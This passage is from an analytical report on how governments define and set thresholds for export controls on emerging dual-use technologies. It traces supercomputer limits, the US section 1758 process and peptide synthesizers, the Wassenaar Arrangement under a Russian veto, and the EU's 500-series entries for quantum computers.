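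In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, citing the lack of a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them. Later that year the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that no single measure was adequate and that the government should drop the controls. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. The lack of an adequate measure explains much of the trouble with computer controls, but politics helped to keep them in place after officials had lost confidence in the measure they were using.

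The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the old score with adjusted peak performance, which the United States and its partners had agreed on in December 2005. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second. It then multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The weights favour exporters of computers built from ordinary processors. But the measure is still a theoretical peak for hardware, and officials who use it have to work out where the two bounds lie.

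### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Department of Defense had meanwhile been trying to identify sensitive technologies without relying on one number. In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, argued that the United States paid too much attention to products and too little to knowledge. Its work became known as the Bucy report, after the task force's leader, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments. A country that learns how to make a radar chip, rather than just buying one, can produce enough to equip an army. The report therefore gave priority to design and manufacturing know-how, and to the most effective ways of passing it on, such as building a complete factory for a foreign customer and training the staff.

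Congress adopted the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Department of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. The list was to focus on know-how, essential production and testing equipment, and goods that came with sophisticated instruction in their use. A technology was supposed to qualify only if the countries of concern did not have it and could not get it elsewhere, and if it would let them significantly improve a military system. These two tests are similar to the lower and upper bounds for computers, but are expressed in words instead of Mtops. Working groups of specialists from government, industry and universities applied them field by field. The department later added a companion volume, the Developing Science and Technologies List, for technologies still under development.

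The main list had no legal force of its own. It was meant to help officials decide what to propose for the control list and which licences to grant, but most of them did not find it helpful. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) examined how the Defense Department updated the two lists and who used them. FreightWaves, a trade news site, reported that GAO considered the lists to be of "questionable value". The department was supposed to update them every four years but rarely did, partly because it depended on volunteers from industry. Export control officials at both Defense and Commerce considered them too broad, hard to use and out of date. The Air Force had told its staff not to use them.

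The department then tried to repair the main list. It asked users what they needed, added a search function and updated every section at least once. In 2013 GAO found that the list was out of date again and that updates had stopped. The department had taken the public version off the internet and put a warning on the restricted one. Officials planned to rely on contributions from users, but the users had not agreed to this and there was little money for it. Export control officials did not use the list, although it was originally meant for export control. GAO also found that the compendium of emerging technologies was outdated and that nobody had revised two of its sections since 1999.

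Part of the failure came from a shortage of money and staff, which a better way of judging technologies would not have fixed. But the Militarily Critical Technologies List was probably easier to neglect because outdated entries did not block exports, so companies had little reason to demand corrections. When the computer threshold became outdated, by contrast, manufacturers lost sales and complained until the government acted. Goodman and colleagues observed that officials tended to postpone reviews until such pressure had built up.

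### Sales data and known users

The officials who set computer thresholds had evidence from the market and from military users in their own government, which people who assess an undeployed technology lack. They could look up prices, ask manufacturers how many machines they had sold, and see from the Top500 that in June 1995 at least 250 installed computers were more powerful than the lower bound. Among the military users, an engineer who ran a radar program every day could at least make an informed guess about the smallest computer it needed.

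If a laboratory has built the only two examples of a new device, there are no dealers or second-hand buyers from whom to estimate a lower bound. There may be no upper bound either, because nobody has yet used the device for a military task and learned how well it must perform. Officials can still ask the questions behind the two-bound method, but they will have to answer them by forecasting what competitors will build and what armies will want.

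Even for computers, officials knew much less about foreign users than about American ones. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) did a second round of the analysis in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They asked American national security agencies which countries could use powerful computers productively, and for what, but received few answers.

Forecasts were also a problem. In January 2002 the government raised the threshold to 190,000 Mtops, the performance of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which it expected to be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reviewed the decision that August. According to IT World Canada, it found that the forecast had not come true and that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry. GAO surveyed ten companies, and only one had such a server.

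## The United States' search for "emerging and foundational" technologies since 2018

In section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018, Congress told the government to search all of science and industry for sensitive technologies that it did not yet control, including some still in development. This was a wider task than setting limits for computers, where officials knew which product they were dealing with.

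### What section 1758 requires

The Export Control Reform Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies grew out of concern about business deals with China, according to a guide by the law firm Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). A draft bill would have let the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks also review joint ventures that American companies formed overseas. After many hearings, a consensus emerged that this would cover many harmless ventures but miss the same technology when a company transferred it through an ordinary sale. Congress therefore told officials to identify the technologies of concern and control their export in any kind of deal.

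The U.S. Code requires the President to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that the main existing controls do not cover. They must use both public and classified information and give the public a chance to comment. The Commerce Department must then require a licence at least for exports to countries under an American embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international group control each technology. If the group has not done so after three years, officials may decide whether to keep the unilateral American control.

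The Act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational", but it requires officials to consider three things: how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. None of these is a measure of maturity, so an untested idea in an American laboratory and a reliable machine from an American factory could be rated the same on all three.

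Yet Congress clearly expected officials to look at immature technology under the Act, though it left them to decide what stage is too early. The Act requires an advisory committee of outside experts to identify technologies that may be developed over five or ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* describes the committee's task as finding them "as early as possible in their developmental stages".

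According to the law firm Akin Gump, the Bureau of Industry and Security already had the power to control unlisted items, and in 2012 it had set up a temporary class for what it described as "typically emerging technologies". Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made the search for such technologies mandatory.

### Two requests for a definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security began by asking the public for criteria for identifying these technologies. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, quantum technology, robotics and hypersonics, in which the bureau hoped to find specific technologies. Some categories covered most of a scientific field. The examples under artificial intelligence ranged from speech recognition to specialised chips and included expert systems, a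 kind of software that companies had used since the 1980s.

The notice ended with seven requests for comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked, among other things, how to define an emerging technology, which criteria to apply within the categories, and how far development had come in the United States and elsewhere. Only the last request mentioned "the stage of development or maturity level" that would justify a control. Companies first had 30 days to reply, but the bureau later extended the deadline to 10 January 2019. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) described the task as identifying "undefined emerging technologies for non-specific national security concerns".

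Many respondents said that the list was too broad and that much of it was not emerging. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group quoted in Roll Call's *What counts as ‘foundational’ tech?*, wrote that many of the technologies had been in development for decades and had mass-market uses. Toyota warned that companies might move their research out of the United States if the country acted alone, and asked for the narrowest and most precise technical criteria possible. Universities and research laboratories feared that broad controls would hamper basic research and its transfer to industry.

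The Center for Democracy and Technology judged maturity by adoption. That is a fair reading of "emerging", but a field with mass-market products can still contain a new and dangerous item. The fact that phones have recognised their owners' faces for years is little help in deciding whether a government should require an export licence for a system that can pick one person out of a stadium crowd from a drone.

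In Roll Call's report, an executive at a car technology company raised a more basic difficulty. The notice left open whether the government would control a technology because of what it can do or control only certain applications of it. Someone can write a novel or a weapons manual with the same word processor. He added that a self-driving car relies on a suite of sensors and software, so "self-driving technology" doesn't correspond to any one product.

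In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to "foundational", the other undefined word. Its *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) offered no categories. It described foundational technologies as ones that may need stricter controls if a present or potential use threatens national security, and pointed to items with weak controls or none, such as some chip-making equipment, lasers and underwater systems. It proposed illegal attempts to buy an item as one kind of evidence, since these may show that a foreign military depends on American supplies. Such evidence would give officials some of the information about foreign users that they had lacked for supercomputers, but only for products already on sale. The last of the notice's eight requests for comment again included the level of maturity that would warrant a control.

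### The end of the two classes

In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped classifying technologies as either "emerging" or "foundational". Its *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins, announced that the bureau would instead call every technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology". The bureau said that sorting technologies had sometimes delayed controls, and that the Act neither required definitions of the two classes nor treated them differently.

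The toxins were a good example of the problem. Algae, bacteria and corals make them naturally, so the toxins themselves are hardly emerging and might count as foundational. But new methods and equipment, which could count as emerging, had made them easier to synthesise and purify. The bureau added that a technology may be a routine improvement for one company while its competitors are still developing it, which means its maturity depends on which company an official examines.

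Some commenters wanted specific parameters to define foundational technologies. The bureau replied in the proposal that the suggested parameters did not meaningfully separate foundational technologies from emerging ones, and that it preferred to spend its resources on finding the technologies that mattered.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, faulted the Commerce Department for not having drawn up lists of these technologies. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* counted 38 emerging technologies on the control list, but no foundational ones, by the time the department moved to drop the distinction. Representative Michael McCaul feared that foundational technologies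 would now escape control. He had some reason to complain, because members of Congress had dropped a plan to screen overseas joint ventures in exchange for the search for emerging and foundational technologies.

### The department's review questions

The bureau still needed a way to choose technologies. An interagency steering committee now considers candidates, and its core members from Defense, Energy and State are all expected to suggest some. *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, by Gonzalez and Koren, two division directors at the bureau, sets out the committee's questions under six headings and applies them to peptide synthesizers, machines that build chains of amino acids. The table condenses the questions and this example.

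| Heading | What the committee considers | Answers for peptide synthesizers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, maturity and adoption | American origin, technology readiness level, present or likely adoption | Partly American; on sale in the United States and abroad; several industries use them |
| National security concerns | Military, intelligence or criminal uses | Possibly a simpler way to make toxins that now come from living organisms |
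| Export controls review | Whether a control is workable, protects a military advantage or hurts competitiveness | Controls cover toxins but not the machines; a clear technical limit is probably enforceable |
| Applications and enabling technologies | Present uses, military risks, specialised equipment | Drug development and research; the machines need software, chemicals, electronics and robotics |
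| U.S. industrial landscape | Market size, likely exporters, foreign ownership | Several American producers; a world market of about $780 million in 2023, including services |
| Foreign availability | Foreign developers, chance that partners adopt similar controls | Companies based in Britain and Sweden make them, so partners' help is critical |

The first heading covers two of the three meanings of maturity, engineering readiness and adoption, and the second comes close to the third, the capability of concern. However, the questions have no weights or passing mark. A technology at readiness level 9 could need controls urgently because it already works, or it could be too late to control because everyone has it. Gonzalez and Koren give no readiness level for the synthesizers and say only that the technology is commercialised. The machines became a candidate for control because of the fear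 of toxins, and their maturity mainly made the other questions easy to answer.

Foreign availability has the most developed test. An item must actually be obtainable from a non-American source, in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. In 2015 officials visited a Chinese maker of plasma etching tools, which carve patterns into chips, and a chip factory that used one. They then lifted the national security control on that type of tool. In 2023 the bureau controlled newer etching tools that can work with atomic precision and were available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Gonzalez and Koren conclude that officials should set "control levels above foreign availability", the same rule that sets the lower bound for computers.

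The evidence listed for this test includes sales receipts, shipping documents, operating manuals and mass production. The young technologies that officials look for under section 1758 often have none of these.

### From a feared toxin to one millimole

A peptide synthesizer adds amino acids to a chain one at a time, and any step can fail. If each step works 99% of the time, about 61% of chains with 50 amino acids will be complete, but only 5% of those with 300. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Section 1758 Technology Export Controls* (2022), established methods routinely made good chains of around 50 amino acids, and recent advances had pushed some past 100. The protein toxins on the control list average about 300 amino acids, though conotoxins have only 10 to 100.

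Five comments responded to the notice's questions about the state of the technology, its availability abroad and expected progress on length, accuracy and folding, since a protein has to fold into the right shape to work. One commenter thought the machines could make no listed toxins except conotoxins, and not enough of those to be a serious threat. Others noted that people already made most large batches by hand, and that customers could buy unrestricted machines in Europe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) accepted that the machines were limited to shorter toxins, but believed they could make enough to kill people. It promised to seek agreement with partners but kept the option of acting alone.

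The bureau's first proposal covered machines that were at least partly automated, could make chains of more than 75 amino acids, and could produce 100 milligrams at 75% purity in one run. The length threshold fell between chains of 50, which were routine, and chains of 100, which were newly possible. It also excluded machines that could make only short chains, although the bureau agreed that short toxins were the ones the machines could make at the time.

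Nobody commented on the proposal, but the final entry was quite different. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) dropped the criteria for length and purity. The entry covers synthesizers that are partly or entirely automated and can make at least 1 millimole of peptide. A millimole is a fixed number of molecules, which weighs about 8 grams for a chain of 75 amino acids. The Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, had agreed on this version.

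Suppose a research machine can make excellent chains of 90 amino acids, but only a tenth of a millimole (about 1 gram) at a time, while a factory machine can make 5 millimoles at a time, but only in chains of up to 40 amino acids. The first proposal would have covered only the research machine, whereas the final entry covers only the factory machine. Both are reasonable definitions of a "capable" synthesizer, and the choice depends on whether officials worry more about long toxins or large batches.

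The new measure is probably easier to check, because the largest batch depends on the size of the vessels, whereas the length and purity of a chain depend on the recipe, the chemicals and the operator's skill. The entry counts the largest vessels that fit the machine, and adds them up if the machine makes several peptides side by side. A seller therefore can't avoid a licence by shipping a small vessel that the buyer can later swap for a bigger one, as buyers of workstations in the 1990s could add processors. But the entry no longer measures chain length, even though the bureau gave progress in chain length as its reason for acting. If a small machine becomes able to make a toxin of 300 amino acids, it will still be below the threshold.

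### The published record

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* lists every section 1758 control, 47 in all. International groups agreed on 46 of them, 31 in the Australia Group and 15 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States imposed the other one on its own.

The total of 46 controls is a misleading measure of how many new technologies officials have found. Of these, 24 are precursor chemicals for chemical weapons and four are the marine toxins, so 28 (61%) are substances. Each substance counts as one control, as does the software for designing a whole class of advanced transistors. If each batch of substances counted as one control, the total would be 20.

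The Section 1758 label also does not clearly separate newer technologies from older ones. The 2024 rule that covered peptide synthesizers also added dipropylamine, another chemical useful for making weapons precursors, and neosaxitoxin, a relative of toxins already on the list. The bureau did not count either as a Section 1758 technology, though it had counted similar substances in 2020 and 2023. Quantum computers are also missing from the tally because the bureau controlled them through a separate rule in September 2024.

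Congress said in the Act's statement of policy, also in the U.S. Code, that the search should be "in addition to traditional efforts" to update the international lists. Nearly everything in the record, however, is an update to those lists. This is partly to the credit of the Bureau of Industry and Security, since a control that partners share is harder to get around. The control on marine toxins was first proposed as an American one, and the bureau's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) made it a shared one within eight months.

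The bureau did not visibly issue controls faster after it stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". In the 45 months before the change, it issued 14 section 1758 controls besides the precursor chemicals. In the 31 months after, it issued five besides the toxins, and the record has no entry later than December 2024. The lack of definitions for the two terms was therefore probably not the main cause of delay. Limited staff may have contributed. GAO reported in June 2025 that the part of the bureau that reviews licences and writes the rules had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while its workload had grown considerably.

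### Software for reading satellite images

The only control that the United States imposed alone was also the only one on artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) put a type of image analysis software into the temporary class created in 2012. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada.

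To fall under the entry, a program had to do four things. It had to let a user mark objects such as vehicles in aerial or satellite images through a graphical interface, and even out differences in scale, colour and rotation between the marked examples. It also had to train a deep convolutional neural network (a common design for recognising images) to detect the object, and use the trained network to find it in other images by matching rotational patterns.

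An engineer could check a program against this description, as a list entry requires, but the description included no measure of performance. A program that found nine tanks in ten and one that found three in ten were equally controlled if they worked in the same way. A better program fell outside the entry if it skipped the rotation step or ran from typed commands with no graphical interface. Where methods change quickly, a description of one method can become outdated even though the capability that worries officials has not changed.

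A control in the temporary class lasted one year unless officials extended it while seeking agreement abroad. The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2020, but the members did not meet that year because of the pandemic, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its first extension. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the control for a third year, the last ordinarily allowed, and Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that officials would try again at that year's plenary. They did not get consensus, and the control expired in January 2023.

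A poor measure of maturity was not the only cause of this. The pandemic prevented the first meeting where the proposal could have been considered, and any member could block it. The bureau's under secretary could also have kept the control in place by finding that this was in the national interest. The entry may have been easier to drop because it was narrow, since software that did the same job in a slightly different way had always been free to export.

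### Does the process favour familiar items?

Chemists know what the precursor chemicals are, how to identify them and which weapons they help to make, so a control-list entry can simply name them. The advisory committee that is supposed to look five to ten years ahead has also spent time on established products. Gonzalez and Koren give the example of its review of the test limits for chips that withstand radiation, which satellites have used for decades.

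Other items were young technologies. In August 2022 the bureau controlled gallium oxide and diamond wafers for a new generation of power electronics, software for designing transistors that chipmakers were only beginning to mass-produce, and know-how for an experimental kind of engine combustion. As with the precursors, a specialist can name the material or structure and say whether a shipment contains it. The process seems to favour items that are easy to describe, as older ones usually are.

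The bureau has a good case for working this way. Richard Ashooh, then the assistant secretary in charge, told executives in 2019 that controls would be "iterative", meaning that officials would add them in small steps rather than write precise definitions of emerging and foundational technology and then control whole categories. Exporters can apply a narrow entry without guessing, foreign governments can see exactly what they are agreeing to, and most research remains uncontrolled.

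Narrow entries take time to develop, however, and they cover only what officials have managed to describe. Officials took 27 months to get from the first notice to a final threshold for the synthesizers, which were on the market throughout. They have much less basis for setting a threshold when a technology has no agreed unit of measurement, as with a general-purpose AI model.

### The 2026 list of technologies

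In August 2026 the White House published a *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* with a new list of critical and emerging technologies. The strategy defines them as a subset of advanced technologies that "are or may become critically important" to national security. The bureau reproduces the list on the same page as its section 1758 controls.

Like the 2018 notice, the list has 14 fields. Biotechnology, quantum information, hypersonics and navigation appear on both. Nuclear energy, directed energy and space technologies now have their own headings, and "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy" has replaced artificial intelligence.

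Such a list can help a government decide where to spend research money or which fields its analysts should watch, but its categories are too broad for an exporter to tell whether to apply for a licence. "Semiconductors and microelectronics" covers the chip in a washing machine as well as the most advanced processor, and "biotechnology" covers brewer's yeast. The definition also leaves out foreign availability and the likely effects of a control, both of which section 1758 requires officials to consider. A field can be vital to national security even if licensing would keep none of its technology from a rival.

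Officials had to take several steps to get from "biotechnology" in the 2018 notice to a threshold of 1 millimole in the 2024 rule. They had to pick a machine, name the harm they feared from it, choose a property to measure, set a number and persuade dozens of governments to accept it. They would have to agree on what to measure before they could set a threshold for "super intelligence".

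## How governments agree on list entries: the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union

If only one country controls an item, a foreign buyer can often order it from another. Governments therefore try to adopt the same list entries, and for most dual-use goods they do so through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, India, Russia and every European Union country except Cyprus, but not China. They decide by consensus, and the WTO describes their decisions as politically binding. This means members promise to put the agreed entries into their own law, but no court can make them.

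### From proposal to list entry

Suppose Norway becomes worried about a cold-atom sensor that lets submarines navigate without GPS. It sends the other members a draft entry with the sensor's technical features, an accuracy threshold and its reasons for wanting a control. National specialists then review the draft in the Experts Group, which meets in Vienna. They might disagree about how to measure accuracy on a moving ship, or find that the threshold would also cover instruments that oil companies use to survey the seabed. Norway can revise the draft between meetings. The Plenary, which takes the Arrangement's decisions, adopts the final version at its annual meeting in December unless a member objects, in which case Norway can propose the sensor again the next year.

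Exporters don't have to follow a new entry until their own government puts it into national rules, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page says that the date may vary from state to state. The plenary described in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) met on 4 and 5 December 2024, and its changes reached EU law more than eleven months later, on 15 November 2025. A threshold that a member proposed at the start of 2024 would have been almost two years old by then. This delay matters little for parachutes, but it can leave a threshold out of date in a field that moves as fast as computing did in the 1990s.

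### The selection criteria

The criteria for choosing dual-use items date from 1994, when governments were still negotiating the Arrangement, and members amended them in 2004 and 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprinted them in a collection of its guidance. An item must be a "major or key" element in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities, which a footnote ties to the Arrangement's separate list of arms. Members should then evaluate:

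- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement (foreign availability)
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it
- whether another international group, such as the Australia Group, already controls it, in which case it should not normally qualify.

None of the criteria concerns the stage of development, so an item can qualify however new it is, even if it has no customers. Adoption matters slightly for the Sensitive List, a shorter list of items that members watch more closely, because it should not include materials and components in general commercial use. The guidance on that list leaves members to set thresholds "on a case-by-case basis" and offers no method for doing so, such as the lower and upper bounds that Goodman and colleagues worked out for computers.

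The first test, whether a technology is a key element of a military capability, comes closest to the third meaning of maturity, the capability of concern. Officials can easily apply it to laser rangefinders, because tanks already carry them. Nobody has yet used a quantum computer to break an enemy's codes, so calling it a key element is a forecast. The criteria do not specify how likely or how soon the military use must be, so two members could interpret them differently without either being wrong.

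The requirement for a clear specification protects exporters from vague rules, but it also gives members a formal reason to leave out young technologies that they cannot measure. A technology can therefore stay off the list even when every member considers it dangerous.

Members also remove items from the list when they no longer see any military significance in them. They did so for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

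### Consensus after 2022

Russia is a member of the Arrangement and one of the main targets of Western export controls, which cut off much of its supply of advanced technology after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has since used its veto to block updates to the Arrangement's control lists.

*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that governments can know whom to direct the controls against, control the movement of technology, and define the items. The war destroyed any agreement on whom to target, but it did not make a laser or a milling machine any harder to define.

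Members still agreed on less contentious changes in 2025, updating entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute, calls such updates incremental and says a Russian veto blocked several additions. Members could not add quantum computing, advanced chip-making tools or additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

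SIPRI notes that a growing number of the states that wanted these controls adopted controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed in the Arrangement. These states could therefore build on the technical work done there, even though the Plenary could not turn it into common entries.

### Matching national lists

The American quantum controls of September 2024 gave other governments an incentive to copy them, because exports to countries with equivalent controls need no individual licence. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) names Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom among the countries that qualify. The article reports on an analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

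An American company can ship a quantum computer to a university in Osaka without applying for a licence. To ship the same machine to a university in a friendly country that has no quantum controls, it has to apply for one, even if officials are likely to approve it. That country can remove the delay by adopting the American entry. The United States also gains from such controls. The Osaka university could not simply resell its machine abroad, because Japan requires a licence to export a quantum computer to any destination (Gorman and Pugh, 2026, *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology*).

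The change from one shared agreement to separate national controls left gaps because governments introduced their controls at different times. Many quantum computers use superconducting chips that only work at a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and the main makers of the refrigerators that cool them are Oxford Instruments in Britain and Bluefors in Finland. Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence to supply the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, but the academy reportedly bought refrigerators from Bluefors instead, before Finland had fully put its controls in place. Within two years of the first controls, Chinese organisations had also begun factory production of their own refrigerators. This foreign availability weakened the case for controlling them.

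Cho and Shagina call the new approach "anticipatory containment". Export controls have usually begun with mature products and spread later to the materials and machines used to make them. With quantum computing, governments placed export controls on almost the whole supply chain before there was much of a market for the computers. Some of the controlled inputs are already mature, which makes this approach less speculative than it seems. Laboratories have bought refrigerators of this kind for decades, and an engineer can specify one by its temperature and cooling power without knowing whether superconducting chips will prove to be the best way to build a quantum computer.

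Governments can also restrict sales to named buyers instead of defining the technology. According to MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, the United States put the Chinese company Origin Quantum and much of the Chinese quantum sector on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it, after Origin Quantum built a 72-qubit computer. Officials need evidence about the company to do this, but they don't need to set a threshold. However, they must already know who the buyer is, and an American list does not generally control German equipment, which Origin Quantum had used to build its computer.

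### The European Union's 500-series

The EU has a common control list, Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, but national authorities decide on licences. The European Commission updates the list each year, and before 2025 it added only what Wassenaar and the other international groups had agreed. When Wassenaar stalled, the Commission had no agreed entry for quantum computers to add.

Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state to control unlisted items on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists seven countries that used national lists for emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. It warns that their lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Cho and Shagina count six countries with quantum controls and consider those controls closely aligned with the American ones.

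Even small differences between members' controls are a problem in a single market, because goods move freely within it. A distributor could in principle buy a controlled component in Spain, take it to a member state without a matching control and export it from there. Article 10 only partly prevents this, because authorities in the second country can apply the Spanish control only after telling the exporter that the component may be meant for a use that threatens public security.

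The Commission raised the need for common controls in a White Paper in January 2024. New legislation would probably have taken years, but the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend the common list itself to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups. According to an explanatory text by the European Commission (2025), the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission could act on these commitments even though the Arrangement had not reached consensus on them.

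The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the remaining steps. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day. It was the first to include items that the international groups had not agreed on. These items have codes in a new "500-series", such as 4A506 for quantum computers, whose American code is 4A906.

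The quantum additions cover quantum computers (by number of qubits and error rate), electronics for very low temperatures, signal amplifiers, cooling systems and equipment for testing chips at low temperatures. Other additions cover chip-making tools, advanced chips, heat-resistant coatings, metal 3D printers and peptide synthesizers. The Australia Group had already agreed to control the synthesizers. Britain, which had introduced national quantum controls in 2024, adopted similar 500-series entries in December 2025.

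The EU has since repeated the procedure. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes a second update, which combines decisions the international groups took in 2025 with further commitments EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions include tools for inspecting the masks used to print the most advanced chips. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide for exporters, gives 20 November 2026 as the date the update took effect. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) likewise proposes one set of changes agreed in the international groups and another on emerging technologies. Governments now have a regular way to adopt controls despite the veto, but the resulting rules do not bind Wassenaar members that stay out.

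### Critical technologies and risk assessments

The Commission has also tried to identify the whole fields of technology that matter most to the EU's economic security. In October 2023 it recommended ten areas for risk assessment, using three criteria: how far a technology could transform other sectors or make them more productive, how useful it is to both civilian and military users, and whether someone could use it to violate human rights. It put advanced semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and biotechnology first.

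Early-stage technology can meet these criteria more easily than Wassenaar's, because they all concern what a technology might do. A universal quantum computer could score highly on the first criterion even if it never left the laboratory. But the criteria do not include a readiness level, an estimate of when the effects might arrive or a requirement to define an item. Officials can use them to choose a field to study, but would need other evidence to decide which machines in that field require a licence.

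The Commission wanted to assess the first four areas jointly with member states by the end of 2023. CMS's *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* (2025) reports that the EU was still preparing coordinated risk assessments for quantum technology when the 2025 control list was about to take effect. The list entries came from proposals in Wassenaar and national controls, so they did not have to wait for the assessments. This made action faster, but the Commission did not base the quantum threshold on a joint assessment of how advanced the technology was.

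The EU's terms reflect the same division. In its quantum strategy, the European Commission uses "dual-use potential" for the capacity to serve both civilian and security purposes, and notes that this is broader and more forward-looking than the legal term "dual-use items". A quantum gravity sensor that maps groundwater has dual-use potential if a navy might one day use it to navigate, but it becomes a listed item only when officials describe it in an entry.

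### What industry wants

European companies have mostly asked for controls that are easier to comply with, not for their removal. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, wants them to be predictable, the same across member states and focused on "clearly defined high-risk cases". *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked the EU in 2026 for faster licensing. Among other things, QuIC wants the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a standing authorisation that lets companies send most listed items to a few close partners, including the United States, Japan and Britain, without applying for each shipment.

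South Korea's omission from EU001 is odd if the aim is to keep technology among states with common controls. South Korea belongs to Wassenaar and took over as chair of the Plenary for 2026. But membership alone cannot be enough for the EU, since Russia is also a member. Before extending EU001 to South Korea, officials would want to know whether it controls the same quantum items and how well it enforces the rules on resale.

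Ivezic points out that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. QuIC's complaint may well be justified, since a start-up can lose an order over a delay of a few months. But without figures, nobody can tell whether quantum exporters wait longer than others or what causes the delay. A clearer definition would help if officials spend weeks working out whether a prototype has enough working qubits to fall under 4A506. It would change little if they agree at once that it does and then spend weeks investigating the buyer. In that case, adding South Korea to EU001 would help only with sales to South Korea.

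The European Commission had a chance to collect such figures in 2026. It held a public consultation from 23 July to 15 October for its evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation, with separate surveys for companies and researchers, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. The most useful figures would separate the time officials spend classifying a product from the time they spend judging the buyer.

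### A missing yardstick or political conflict?

There are plausible political and technical reasons why governments have found it hard to agree on definitions. *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (2024), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, traces the political pressure for quantum controls to China's rapid technological rise, the stalemate in the international groups, and unilateral American action since 2018. MERICS argues that many European countries agree that some Chinese quantum technology is a security risk, but that controls on specific technologies are harder to design in an emerging field. Comparing what happened to different items gives some idea of how much each reason explains.

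| Item | In the Wassenaar Arrangement | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment | Members updated the entries in 2025 | Members put the changes into their own law |
| Quantum cryptography products | Already on the list | Japan requires a licence for every destination |
| Advanced chip-making tools and metal 3D printers | No agreement on new entries | The EU added entries in 2025 |
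| Quantum computers | No agreement | National controls by 2024, EU entry in 2025 |
| Software for reading satellite images | The American proposal failed | The only national control expired in 2023 |

The chip-making tools are the best evidence for the political explanation. Manufacturers have sold such tools for decades and can measure their performance precisely, yet the members could not agree on new entries for them. The members do have an entry for quantum cryptography, a younger technology than lasers, because no member blocked it.

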